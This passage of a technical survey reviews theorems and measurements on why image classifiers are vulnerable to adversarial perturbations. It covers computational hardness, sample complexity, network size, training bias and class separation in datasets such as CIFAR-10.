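Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so deriving their existence from the hardness of image classification would be surprising only because of the source. How surprising depends on how often natural problems are hard in typical cases. Bubeck and colleagues list several problems that were not invented for cryptography but are believed to be hard, and are provably hard for statistical query algorithms. These include finding a group of mutually connected nodes planted in a random network, estimating a high-dimensional Gaussian from partly corrupted data, and learning a function computed by a small neural network.

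For learning problems, typical-case hardness also nearly implies one-way functions. As Degwekar and colleagues explain, typical-case hardness only requires a way to generate hard instances, whereas a one-way function requires a way to generate hard instances together with their solutions. Labelled data often meet this requirement, because a program can choose the label first and then generate an example to match. Almost any learning problem of this kind would therefore yield one-way functions if it were hard in typical cases, with or without an attacker. The optimistic argument would have been right about ordinary image classification back when no program did it well, but a single success is only weak evidence for the argument.

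The theorem also assumes that the task is drawn at random from a family and that a typical draw is hard. Robust image classification could be hard only in the weaker sense used by Gourdeau and colleagues, where different learners may fail on different members of the family. Theorists don't expect this weaker hardness to yield one-way functions, so the surprise argument would not apply.

Hardness might also protect classifiers, by making damaging changes too hard for an attacker to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) shows how to do this for a modified learning problem. It leaves open whether the approach can work for natural problems such as image classification, and whether it would yield one-way functions.

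### Halfspaces

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) describes the earlier hard tasks as artificial because they don't correspond to natural classes of functions. Theorists have also studied robust learning for simple classes that nobody designed to be hard, but the 2023 thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* describes the computational side of robust learning as less understood than the statistical side.

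Halfspaces are the easiest case because the worst attack on them in the maximum norm is the sign-based shift that Goodfellow and colleagues applied to linear scores. A halfspace is robust on an example if the score is on the correct side by more than this shift can move it. This condition is convex in the weights, so standard optimization methods can find a robust halfspace in polynomial time if one exists. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan proved this for the maximum norm in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019), and the halfspace found is robust at the same radius as the one assumed to exist.

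Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, extended the result to many other kinds of attack. The extension requires a fast procedure that checks whether the attacker may turn one input into another and, if not, returns a flat boundary between the forbidden input and all the permitted ones. It covers rotations and shifts of images if such a procedure is available for them. They also gave an efficient algorithm for data in which each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, for attacks measured in any of the usual norms.

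Labels that are wrong in an arbitrary pattern make the problem much harder. Even without an attacker, it is then intractable in general to learn a halfspace that is slightly better than guessing. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore relaxed the goal. The learned halfspace has to be robust only at, say, 90% of the radius, and it may make 10% more errors than the best robust halfspace. Let $\gamma$ be the radius relative to the size of the inputs and $d$ the number of dimensions. Up to polynomial factors, their algorithm takes time

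$$2^{O(1/\gamma^2)} \ \text{for the Euclidean norm}, \qquad d^{\,O(1/\gamma^2)} \ \text{for the maximum norm}.$$

The algorithm uses an existing learner that makes at most $M$ mistakes on correctly labelled data. It repeatedly picks a random example that the current halfspace gets wrong, treats its label as correct, and passes it to the learner. Until the halfspace is good enough, each pick has at least a small constant chance of being correctly labelled. The chance that all the picks are correctly labelled shrinks exponentially with $M$, so the algorithm has to restart exponentially many times. For the Euclidean norm, $M$ is of order $1/\gamma^2$. For the maximum norm, $M$ is larger by a factor of $\log d$, so for fixed $\gamma$ the number of restarts grows as a power of $d$.

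Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that, for the maximum norm, no algorithm that outputs a halfspace can be much faster if the permitted loss of radius is small enough. The proof relies on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, the maximum norm, which researchers usually use for image classifiers, is provably the harder one in this setting.

### Quadratic classifiers and conjunctions

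Robustness becomes computationally difficult with a slightly richer class, even if every label is right. A degree-2 polynomial threshold function classifies an input by the sign of a polynomial that may contain squares and pairwise products of the input values. Ordinary learning is easy because the polynomial is linear in its coefficients. But finding the worst attack in the maximum norm requires maximizing a quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard.

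Awasthi and colleagues settled for approximate attacks, so their algorithm guarantees robustness only at a radius smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this factor is about 2.8 if we ignore constants, so a radius of 8/255 would shrink to a little under 3/255.

Learning from a single example is easy, however hard the attack is to compute, because a classifier that always gives that example's label is perfectly robust. To rule this out, Awasthi and colleagues constructed about $n^2$ labelled points that force any robust quadratic classifier to be close to a polynomial of their choice. They chose a polynomial that encodes a hard optimization problem, so whether a robust learner succeeded or failed would reveal the answer to that problem. Under standard assumptions, every efficient algorithm that outputs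 a quadratic classifier must therefore lose some radius, and the loss grows with $n$.

Those $n^2$ points are not natural data, although quadratic classifiers are a natural class of functions. The theorem also doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that does better on the same points by outputting another kind of classifier, such as a neural network.

For some simple classes, the obstacle to robust learning is a shortage of data, which more computing time would not fix. One such class is monotone conjunctions, rules that answer "yes" if all the bits in a certain set are 1. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that, on uniformly random $n$-bit inputs, these rules are robustly learnable if the attacker can flip a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, but not from polynomially many examples if the number grows faster than $\log n$. They compare the classifier's answer on an altered input with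 the true label of that input, not that of the original. A random input satisfies a rule that depends on 40 bits with probability $2^{-40}$, so a million examples will almost certainly all have the label "no", and the learner cannot tell from them which bits matter. Yet an attacker who can flip 20 bits can make more than half of all inputs satisfy the rule.

### Pictures of one fixed size

A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to classify natural images robustly would only concern how computation grows with image size, so it would not establish how much computation 32 × 32 images require. A polynomial-time algorithm could also be impractical at that size. For example, the halfspace algorithm for the maximum norm runs in polynomial time for any fixed $\gamma$. But if we scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, a radius of 8/255 becomes $\gamma \approx 0.063$, and $d^{1/\gamma^2}$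 is about $10^{886}$ for a CIFAR-10 picture, ignoring constants.

Cryptographers have the same problem when they choose key lengths. They have no theorem for how long it takes to factor a number of a given length, so they extrapolate from how the running time of the best known methods grows. For image classifiers, the corresponding evidence is a curve showing how the computation needed for robust training rises with the difficulty of the task.

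Picture size is an awkward measure of that difficulty. A 64 × 64 picture can be reduced to 32 × 32 by averaging each block of four pixels. If the attacker changes no pixel value by more than 8/255, no average changes by more than 8/255 either. A robust classifier for the small pictures can therefore classify the large ones, once they are reduced, with the same robust accuracy and almost no extra computation. The computation required can grow steeply with picture size only if the target accuracy depends on details that the small pictures lack. Plotting training computation against robust accuracy, at one picture size and one radius, avoids this complication.

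## Theorems behind the rival explanations

Theorems also support the other explanations of adversarial examples. Like the hardness results, these theorems mostly concern idealized data, so their relevance to photographs depends on whether photographs satisfy the assumptions.

### Smoothly generated pictures

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove the theorem that most directly supports the view that no robust classifier exists. They assume that pictures come from a generator that draws a vector $z$ of $d$ random numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution and turns it into a picture $g(z)$. The numbers might stand for things like the lighting or the shape of an object. The generator must be smooth. In the simplest version, it has a Lipschitz constant $L$, so moving $z$ by a distance $t$ changes the picture by at most $Lt$.

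Any classifier that divides the pictures into classes also divides the vectors that generate them. For two equally common classes, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that a flat division, such as $z_1 \ge 0$ against $z_1 < 0$, keeps the most vectors away from the border. Even then, about 95% of vectors are within a distance of 2 of the other class, because a Gaussian value lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. So for at least 95% of pictures, a change of size $2L$ or less is enough to change the classifier's answer. A typical $z$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a distance of 2 is 20% of its length for $d = 100$ but only 2% for $d = 10{,}000$. With more classes, even smaller changes are enough.

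The theorem applies to every way of labelling the pictures, including the correct one. It therefore implies that most pictures lie close to a picture that actually shows something else, which would rule out a robust classifier. Researchers can check this implication on real datasets by measuring the distances between classes.

Bubeck and colleagues reply that $L$ may have to be prohibitively large for the generator to fit real images, given how robust human vision seems to be. Fawzi and colleagues themselves reach a similar conclusion, writing that if human vision resists small changes, no generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images. For example, a separate generator for each class could leave a gap between the classes.

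They trained a generator with $d = 100$ on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. According to the resulting bound, changes of at most 10% of a picture's length fool any classifier on a quarter of the pictures. But changes of 0.2% were enough for the adversarially trained network they tested, so the theorem would allow a network 50 times as robust.

### Two noisy clouds of points

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task on which robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, even with unlimited computation. Each class is a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, one centered at a point $\theta$ and the other at $-\theta$. The coordinates of $\theta$ are typically of size 1, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, with a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$.

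In an example with $d = 10{,}000$, each coordinate of $\theta$ is −1 or 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the labels are 1 and −1. A single training example, multiplied by its label, can serve as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are a very noisy copy of $\theta$, but most of the noise cancels when the classifier sums over 10,000 coordinates. The score of a new example, multiplied by its label, averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the score almost always has the right sign.

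An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 1/4 can lower the score by a quarter of the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weights are mostly noise and have an average absolute value of about 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 and flips the predicted label of more than half of all examples. If the learner instead averages 25 training examples, the noise in the weights has a standard deviation of 1. Their average absolute value is then about 1.2, the attack lowers the score by only about 2,900, and nearly every example is still classified correctly.

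For a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4 in the maximum norm, Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging succeeds with about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, and that no algorithm does better than guessing with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. At a fixed radius, ignoring constants and the logarithm, robust learning needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary learning, which is 55 times as many for a CIFAR-10 image. The attack in the proof uses only one fixed change per class, so the attacker doesn't need to know the classifier.

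The result depends on the kind of data. In a second task by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is −1 or 1 and matches the example's class label slightly more than half the time. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or 1 undoes the attack and needs no more examples than ordinary learning. They had in mind MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or white. Robust training had worked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

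### How many examples are enough

Bubeck and colleagues answer the two-cloud theorem with an upper bound that holds for any task. Suppose $N$ candidate classifiers are enough to cover a family of tasks, so that each task has one with a robust error of at most $\delta$. As in ordinary learning, a learner that can test every candidate needs a number of examples that grows only with $\log N$. For a robust error of $\delta + \delta'$, the number is of order

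$$\frac{\delta + \delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log N.$$

The two-cloud problem is essentially a family of $N = 2^d$ tasks, so about $d$ examples are enough. The shortage of examples is real but only polynomial. For families that vary continuously, $N$ becomes the number of tasks needed to come close to every member, and $\log N$ is roughly $d'$ for a family described by $d'$ continuous parameters.

We can also apply the bound to neural networks. A network with 100 million weights of 32 bits each is one of at most $2^{3.2\text{ billion}}$ candidates, so a few billion examples, times a factor that depends on the target error, would be enough to find a robust one if it exists. Fewer may be enough, since this is an upper bound. It is therefore implausible that classifying photographs robustly takes exponentially many examples, provided that a network of realistic size can do it. Existing datasets could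 still be far too small, since CIFAR-10, for example, has only 50,000 training images.

### Arbitrary labels on a hypercube

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024), the number of examples needed does grow exponentially. The first $d-1$ coordinates of each example are randomly −1 or 1, so they select a corner of a hypercube. A rule $\phi$ labels each corner −1 or 1, and the paper's family of tasks contains one task for every possible rule. The last coordinate is $\delta\,\phi$, a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

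As in the provably hard tasks, this last coordinate reveals the label until the attacker erases it. A robust classifier has to round the other coordinates to the nearest corner and look up that corner's label, which works against any change of length less than 1. But the labels of different corners are unrelated, so a learner only knows the labels of corners it has seen.

Suppose the learner has 50,000 examples, as many as CIFAR-10 provides, and $d$ is only 23, so there are $2^{22}$ corners, or about 4.2 million. The chance that a new example falls on a corner the learner has already seen is at most 1.2%, and otherwise the learner has to guess. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all the rules, is at most 50.6%, even with unlimited computing time.

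This seems to contradict the upper bound, according to which relatively few examples are enough if robust classifiers exist. But the upper bound depends on the number of candidates, and here that number is enormous. Each of the $2^{d-1}$ corners can have either label, so there are

$$2^{2^{d-1}}$$

possible rules. The base-2 logarithm of this number is $2^{d-1}$, so the upper bound itself grows exponentially with $d$. For $d = 23$ the logarithm is about 4.2 million. A direct count gives a similar figure. To reach 99% robust accuracy, the learner has to have seen 98% of the corners, which takes about 16 million random examples, or four per corner. The two theorems therefore agree. Bubeck and colleagues claimed that few examples suffice for families of at most exponential size, and this one is doubly exponential.

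Prach and Lampert also prove that if some classifier is robust at radius $\delta$ in the maximum norm and the inputs lie in $[0,1]^d$, then $37\lceil 1/\delta \rceil^d$ examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius $\delta/2$. With that many examples, almost every test point has a training example of its own class nearby, and all points of other classes are farther away. The number of examples grows exponentially with $d$. For CIFAR-10 images and a final radius of 8/255, it is about $10^{3700}$, which is too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

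The hypercube theorem is weak for photographs because it assumes that the labels are completely arbitrary. A typical arbitrary rule has no description shorter than the list of all its labels, and for $d = 3{,}072$ that list has $2^{3071}$ entries, too many to store. If people classify photographs robustly, they must be using a much more compact rule. Prach and Lampert themselves say that the problem is less drastic on real datasets, where they tested how much adding training pictures helps.

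### Where a shortage of data meets hardness

An algorithm needs at least one step to read each example, so a task that requires exponentially many examples also requires exponential time. Every efficient learner therefore fails on the hypercube tasks, just as it does on the provably hard ones. But the hypercube tasks don't fit the hardness account, because even a learner with unlimited time would need exponentially many examples.

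Replacing the arbitrary rule $\phi$ with a pseudorandom function that has a secret 128-bit key, like the one Degwekar and colleagues used in their task, turns one case into the other. There are then only $2^{128}$ candidate rules, so roughly a thousand examples determine the key. Anyone who has the key can classify robustly and quickly, as the hardness account requires. But an efficient learner without the key cannot tell the labels from arbitrary ones, so it must do almost as badly as it would with the arbitrary rule when $d$ is large enough to rule out memorizing the corners.

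| Task | Number of candidate rules | Examples that identify the rule | Efficient robust learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clouds | about $2^d$ | at most about $d$ | possible, by averaging |
| Hypercube with pseudorandom labels (128-bit key) | $2^{128}$ | about a thousand | impossible for large $d$, by assumption |
| Hypercube with arbitrary labels | $2^{2^{d-1}}$ | about $2^{d-1}$ | impossible for large $d$ |

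So if every practical method fails on a dataset, we can't tell whether the data were insufficient or the search was too hard. Success with more data doesn't prove that the smaller dataset lacked information. At $d = 23$, a thousand examples contain all the information a learner needs, but a learner with 16 million can memorize almost all the corners and do well even if the labels are pseudorandom. For someone who trains image classifiers, the useful question is how much data and computation together would be enough.

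### Classifiers that are too simple

Another rival explanation is that robust classification requires a more complex classifier than ordinary classification does. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, argues that this requirement comes from the task itself, whereas sample complexity and computational hardness concern learning. If a learning algorithm searches only classifiers that are too simple, neither more data nor a better search will produce a robust one.

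His simpler example resembles the binary task of Schmidt and colleagues. The label is 1 or −1, and each coordinate equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The attacker can change each coordinate by 1/2. The sum of 100,000 coordinates almost always has the same sign as the label, but its magnitude is only about 2,000 on average, and the attacker can move it by 50,000. No choice of weights makes a linear classifier highly robust, but rounding each coordinate to 1 or −1 before adding them completely removes the effect of the attack.

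The example also produces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A rule that uses a single coordinate has a clean accuracy of 51%, and the attack doesn't reduce it, since a change of 1/2 cannot reverse the sign of a 1. A rule that adds three coordinates has a clean accuracy of 51.5%, but under attack the sum keeps the correct sign only if all three coordinates are right, which happens 13% of the time. People had observed such a trade-off in practice, and some took it to be a property of the data. Nakkiran shows that it may result from restricting the search to simple classifiers.

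Rounding adds very little complexity, so Nakkiran gives another example where the difference is exponential. It is nearly the same as the hypercube task, but the labels come from a single function $g$ that cannot be computed, even approximately, in less than exponential time. Robust classifiers exist for this task, but none is efficient to run. Nakkiran concedes that such a hard function is unlikely to appear in nature. He suggests that $g$ might instead be hard only for networks of current size, in which case larger networks would solve the problem.

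### How large a network has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimate the size required. Here the Lipschitz constant belongs to the classifier's score and limits how fast the score can change as the input changes, so a low constant means robustness. Take $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, scaled to a length of about 1, and a model with $p$ parameters. If the model fits the training labels more closely than their noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

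$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the fit goes. Fitting $n$ labels usually takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

To sketch the proof, suppose each label is −1 or 1 at random. When the input dimension $d$ is large, a function with Lipschitz constant $\mathcal{L}$ stays close to its average on almost all inputs, so it can't be near −1 on many inputs and near 1 on many others. The chance that one particular function fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/\mathcal{L}^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of limited size can represent about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/\mathcal{L}^2$.

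For real images, the right value of $d$ is probably much smaller than the number of pixel values, because images vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary pixel patterns. Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the formula gives 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called the comparison highly speculative, but it raised the possibility that ImageNet classifiers lacked robustness simply because they were too small.

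The theorem relies on noisy labels, which limits what it can explain. Without noise, a small smooth function might fit the data perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke point out that even when labels are noisy, a trainer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by stopping before the network starts to fit the noise. They also stress that the theorem relates training error to the worst-case slope, and that the connection with robust accuracy on new pictures is an open problem.

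The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant on most inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption and obtains a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for arbitrary data in a bounded region. Without the factor $d$, this version requires only about one parameter per example. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes other assumptions, such as that the examples are independent and the output is a single number, but its extensions still apply only to models that fit below the noise level. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other work has extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

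In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) assume that the two classes are a fixed distance apart, so a robust classifier exists. A network with about $nd$ parameters can then robustly classify all $n$ training examples, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. For CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million parameters if every pixel value counts as a dimension. But some data require a network whose size grows exponentially with $d$ to achieve high robust accuracy on new examples, even if a flat boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension $k$, the required size still grows exponentially with $k$. Li and colleagues conjecture that practical networks have low robust accuracy on test images because they are too small, and that better algorithms would not fix this.

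The hypercube tasks show how this can happen. Their classes are well separated along the large coordinates, and the sign of the last coordinate gives a flat boundary between them. But to represent the robust classifier for every rule, a network architecture must be able to produce all $2^{2^{d-1}}$ labellings, which takes exponentially many parameters. The theorem is therefore about the worst data that fit the description, which may not include photographs. It holds for any model whose capacity grows at most polynomially with its number of parameters. If the brain is such a model and its vision is robust, photographs must have some structure that makes them easier to classify robustly.

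### Networks with random weights

The last group of theorems supports the explanation that the training method causes adversarial examples. Training starts from random weights, and random networks are already easy to fool. Theorists first proved this for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Image classifiers are more often convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but doesn't show how an attacker could find them.

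*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) showed that a single gradient step is enough to change the class that a random convolutional network assigns to a typical input. For inputs with $d$ values, the Euclidean length of the step is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ times that of the input, or about 2% for 3,072 values, ignoring constants. The sign of the network's output decides the class. With high probability, the output is at most some constant $a$ in size, its slope at the input is at least a constant $C$, and the slope changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Following the gradient for that distance therefore shifts the output by at least $4a/3$, which exceeds $a$ and so is enough to reverse the sign.

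The proof requires a fixed number of layers. It also requires smooth units, which excludes the usual ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs. The number of values at each position must grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, whereas a colour photograph has three values per pixel whatever its size. More importantly, these theorems only cover networks before training, so they don't establish whether training removes the fragility.

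### Training that prefers a fragile network

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) describe conditions under which ordinary training ends with a fragile network even though a robust one exists. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the training examples have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular.

Two different networks can correctly label the same 2,500 exactly perpendicular training examples in 10,000 dimensions, half in each class and all of length 100. The first has a separate unit for each example, with a threshold that keeps the unit off for all the others. No change of length 25 or less to a training example alters the label this network gives it. The second has just two units, one for each class, whose weights are proportional to the sum of the examples in that class.

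But the two-unit network is easy to fool. The average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label (1 or −1), has a length of only 2 because the examples are perpendicular. Subtracting slightly more than this average from any training example with label 1 flips the network's prediction, as does adding the same amount to any with label −1.

Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, which here favours the fragile network. The squares of its weights can sum to less than 2, compared with about 5,000 for the weights and thresholds of the robust network. More exactly, once gradient descent with infinitesimal steps has fitted the data under the usual losses, it approaches a network that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the size of the weights while giving every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues prove that, with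 $m$ examples in balanced classes, changes of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ fool every such network, however many units it has. The same change works for all of them because it depends only on the training data. This matches the common observation that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

This theorem requires the number of examples to be at most about a third of the dimension, and the limit is lower if the examples are not perpendicular. CIFAR-10 exceeds this limit because it has many more training pictures than dimensions. In experiments on larger sets, however, Vardi and colleagues found that the same kind of change still changed the predicted class of almost all the examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) analyses clustered data and connects the two effects of this preference in training: better accuracy on new data and lower robustness.

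*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also studies clusters, each with its own distinguishing feature. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that gradient descent makes the weights of each hidden unit an average of the cluster centres. An attacker can then perturb an input in the direction opposite to the averaged features, much as in the example with two units. They find the same averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and report that more detailed supervision can make the networks more robust.

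These results explain why ordinary training produces fragile networks. They don't cover adversarial training, which penalizes solutions that small changes to the input can fool. The robust network in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues is easy to find, since a simple formula gives its weights from the training examples. However, it memorizes those examples, and the theorem does not guarantee that it would classify new ones correctly.

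Gradient descent also learns a fragile cue on the provably hard tasks, where no efficient method would do better. Its tendency to find fragile networks could therefore reflect either a poor method or a hard problem. Nakkiran similarly argues that if adversarial training fails even though robust networks exist, the algorithm may be too weak, the networks it learns may be too simple, or both.

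## Measurements of whether image classes can be robustly separated

If no robust classifier exists for a dataset, the dataset should contain conflicts, which are pairs of pictures from different classes that differ by at most twice the perturbation radius. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm, the two pictures would differ by at most about 6.3% of the brightness range in each of their 3,072 values.

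### The nearest picture of another class

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such pairs in the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (ImageNet photographs in nine classes). For every training and test picture, they used an exact search to find the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, in the maximum norm.

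| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Twice that radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every measured distance between classes is more than twice the attack radius. On CIFAR-10, the radius would have to reach 0.106, more than three times the usual value, before an attacker could turn two training images of different classes into the same image. The margin is smallest on SVHN.

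Yang and colleagues removed a few pictures before measuring the distances between classes. Three were among SVHN's 73,257 training examples. Two of these were copies of the same picture, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and the third was a very noisy picture with a clearly wrong label. In Restricted ImageNet, they set aside three photographs that appear both as a cat and as a dog, plus two very noisy ones. The smallest distance would be zero if the duplicates were left in, but so few pictures would lower the best possible classifier's accuracy by less than 0.01%.

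### A classifier made of distances

If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, there is a simple robust classifier. Let $X_i$ be the set of all pictures of class $i$, and let $\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$ be the distance from $x$ to the closest of them. The classifier picks the closest class:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \ \mathrm{dist}(x, X_i).$$

To see that $g$ is robust, take a picture $x$ of class $y$ and let the attacker change it by less than $r$, giving $x'$. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any set changes by less than $r$. The distance to $X_y$ was 0 and the distance to every other class $j$ was at least $2r$, so

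$$\mathrm{dist}(x', X_y) < r < \mathrm{dist}(x', X_j),$$

and $g$ still answers $y$. Yang and colleagues conclude that nothing in these datasets forces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They point out that a well-known theoretical example of such a trade-off relies on classes that overlap.

A version of $g$ built from the CIFAR-10 training pictures alone labels all of them correctly under any change below 0.106. It needs only 50,000 comparisons per picture, which a computer does quickly. So it is easy to find a classifier that is robust on a given set of pictures, and the difficulty is in finding one that is also robust on new pictures.

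Neural networks can represent such classifiers too. Yang and colleagues trained networks of standard design with access to the test pictures, and their accuracy on those pictures under attack was 99.98% for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. This shows that networks of this kind are large enough to be robust on the pictures in these datasets, but it is not evidence that they can be robust on new pictures.

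### Counting the unavoidable errors

The smallest distance gives the radius at which conflicts begin, but not how many errors they cause at larger radii. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculated that number for two classes in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. They took $k$ pictures of each class and linked two pictures from different classes whenever an attacker could turn both into the same picture. The number of links can exceed the number of errors they force. If one odd picture of a cat is linked to 50 pictures of horses, a classifier can misclassify the cat and get all the horses right.

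The right number is $M$, the largest number of links such that no two share a picture. Each of these links costs a separate error, so every classifier makes at least $M$ errors. A classical theorem about such pairings guarantees that some classifier makes exactly $M$. The lowest possible robust loss on these pictures is therefore

$$\frac{M}{2k}.$$

With 2,000 pictures per class and $M = 500$, for example, the best classifier has a robust accuracy of 87.5%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved a more general version, which also covers continuous distributions, using optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for a move is 0 if the attacker can make the two pictures identical and 1 otherwise. If the minimum total penalty is $C$, the lowest possible loss is $(1-C)/2$.

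They applied this to 2,000 training pictures from each of two classes. For CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm, the lowest possible loss is zero up to a radius of about 0.2. At 0.5 it reaches one half, the same as guessing, because the attacker can turn every picture grey. Yang and colleagues found conflicts starting at a radius of 0.106, but their search covered all ten classes and 50,000 pictures, and a larger sample contains closer pairs.

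In the Euclidean norm, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the bound with adversarially trained networks. The gap widened as the radius grew, most of all on CIFAR-10, where training stopped converging beyond a radius of 1.5, while on MNIST it converged up to 3.8. Yet the CIFAR-10 classes become indistinguishable only at a much larger radius than the MNIST classes do. CIFAR-10 was harder to learn robustly even though its classes are better separated, so a lack of separation can't explain the difficulty.

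### More than two classes

With three classes, looking at pairs is not enough. Suppose three pictures come from different classes, and an attacker can make any two of them identical. If the attacker cannot turn all three into the same picture, a classifier that guesses at random between the two possible classes is right half the time. If the attacker can, they can always present that picture, and the classifier is right only a third of the time.

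Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, turned this into an optimization problem. Let $p_v$ be the probability of picture $v$ and $q_v$ the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. For every group $e$ of pictures from different classes that the attacker can turn into one and the same picture, the $q_v$ can add up to at most 1. The highest possible robust accuracy is

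$$\max_{q \ge 0} \ \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every such group } e.$$

This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently unless there are too many groups. (Dai and colleagues note that Trillos, Jacobs and Kim had a more general multi-class theorem at about the same time, though the bounds they computed from it are approximate.)

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four at a Euclidean radius of 3, but including them did not change the bound they had computed from pairs. At radius 2, the lowest possible loss is zero. This is consistent with the finding of no conflicts at 8/255 in the maximum norm, because a change within that limit has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. From a radius of about 4.5, the upper bound on the best achievable loss rises sharply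 and becomes loose, so it is uncertain how well a classifier could do there.

Real classifiers were far from these limits. The best certified classifiers for CIFAR-10 had a loss of 0.6 at radius 1 and 0.8 at radius 2. Dai and colleagues also trained a network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, on 1,000 pictures each of planes, birds and ships. Its loss stayed around 0.6 at a radius where the lowest possible loss is near zero and guessing would give 0.67. Larger networks did only slightly better, and only at the smaller radii. Dai and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from the functions the network can represent or from the optimization.

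The analysis also contains a hardness result. For two classes, the best classifier on a finite set of images is easy to compute. For three or more, finding the best deterministic classifier means finding the largest subset of images with no conflicts, which is NP-hard in general. At the usual radii there are no conflicts, so that subset is the whole dataset. The problem becomes hard only at radii where perfect robust accuracy is already impossible, so the result doesn't support the hardness account.

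### Photographs nobody took

All these measurements cover only the pictures in a dataset, but the proof that $g$ is robust on new pictures requires the full classes to be separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that even if the full classes come close to each other, the close pictures must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

Their own control experiment makes this argument less convincing. They gave the pictures random labels and repeated the search. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures was 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 from test to training pictures, both well above 0.063. Even arbitrary labels therefore pass the test at the usual radius. The maximum norm depends only on the value that differs most, and two separate photographs nearly always differ by more than 0.063 in at least one of their 3,072 values. CIFAR-10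 lacks close pairs from different classes mostly because it lacks close pairs of any kind.

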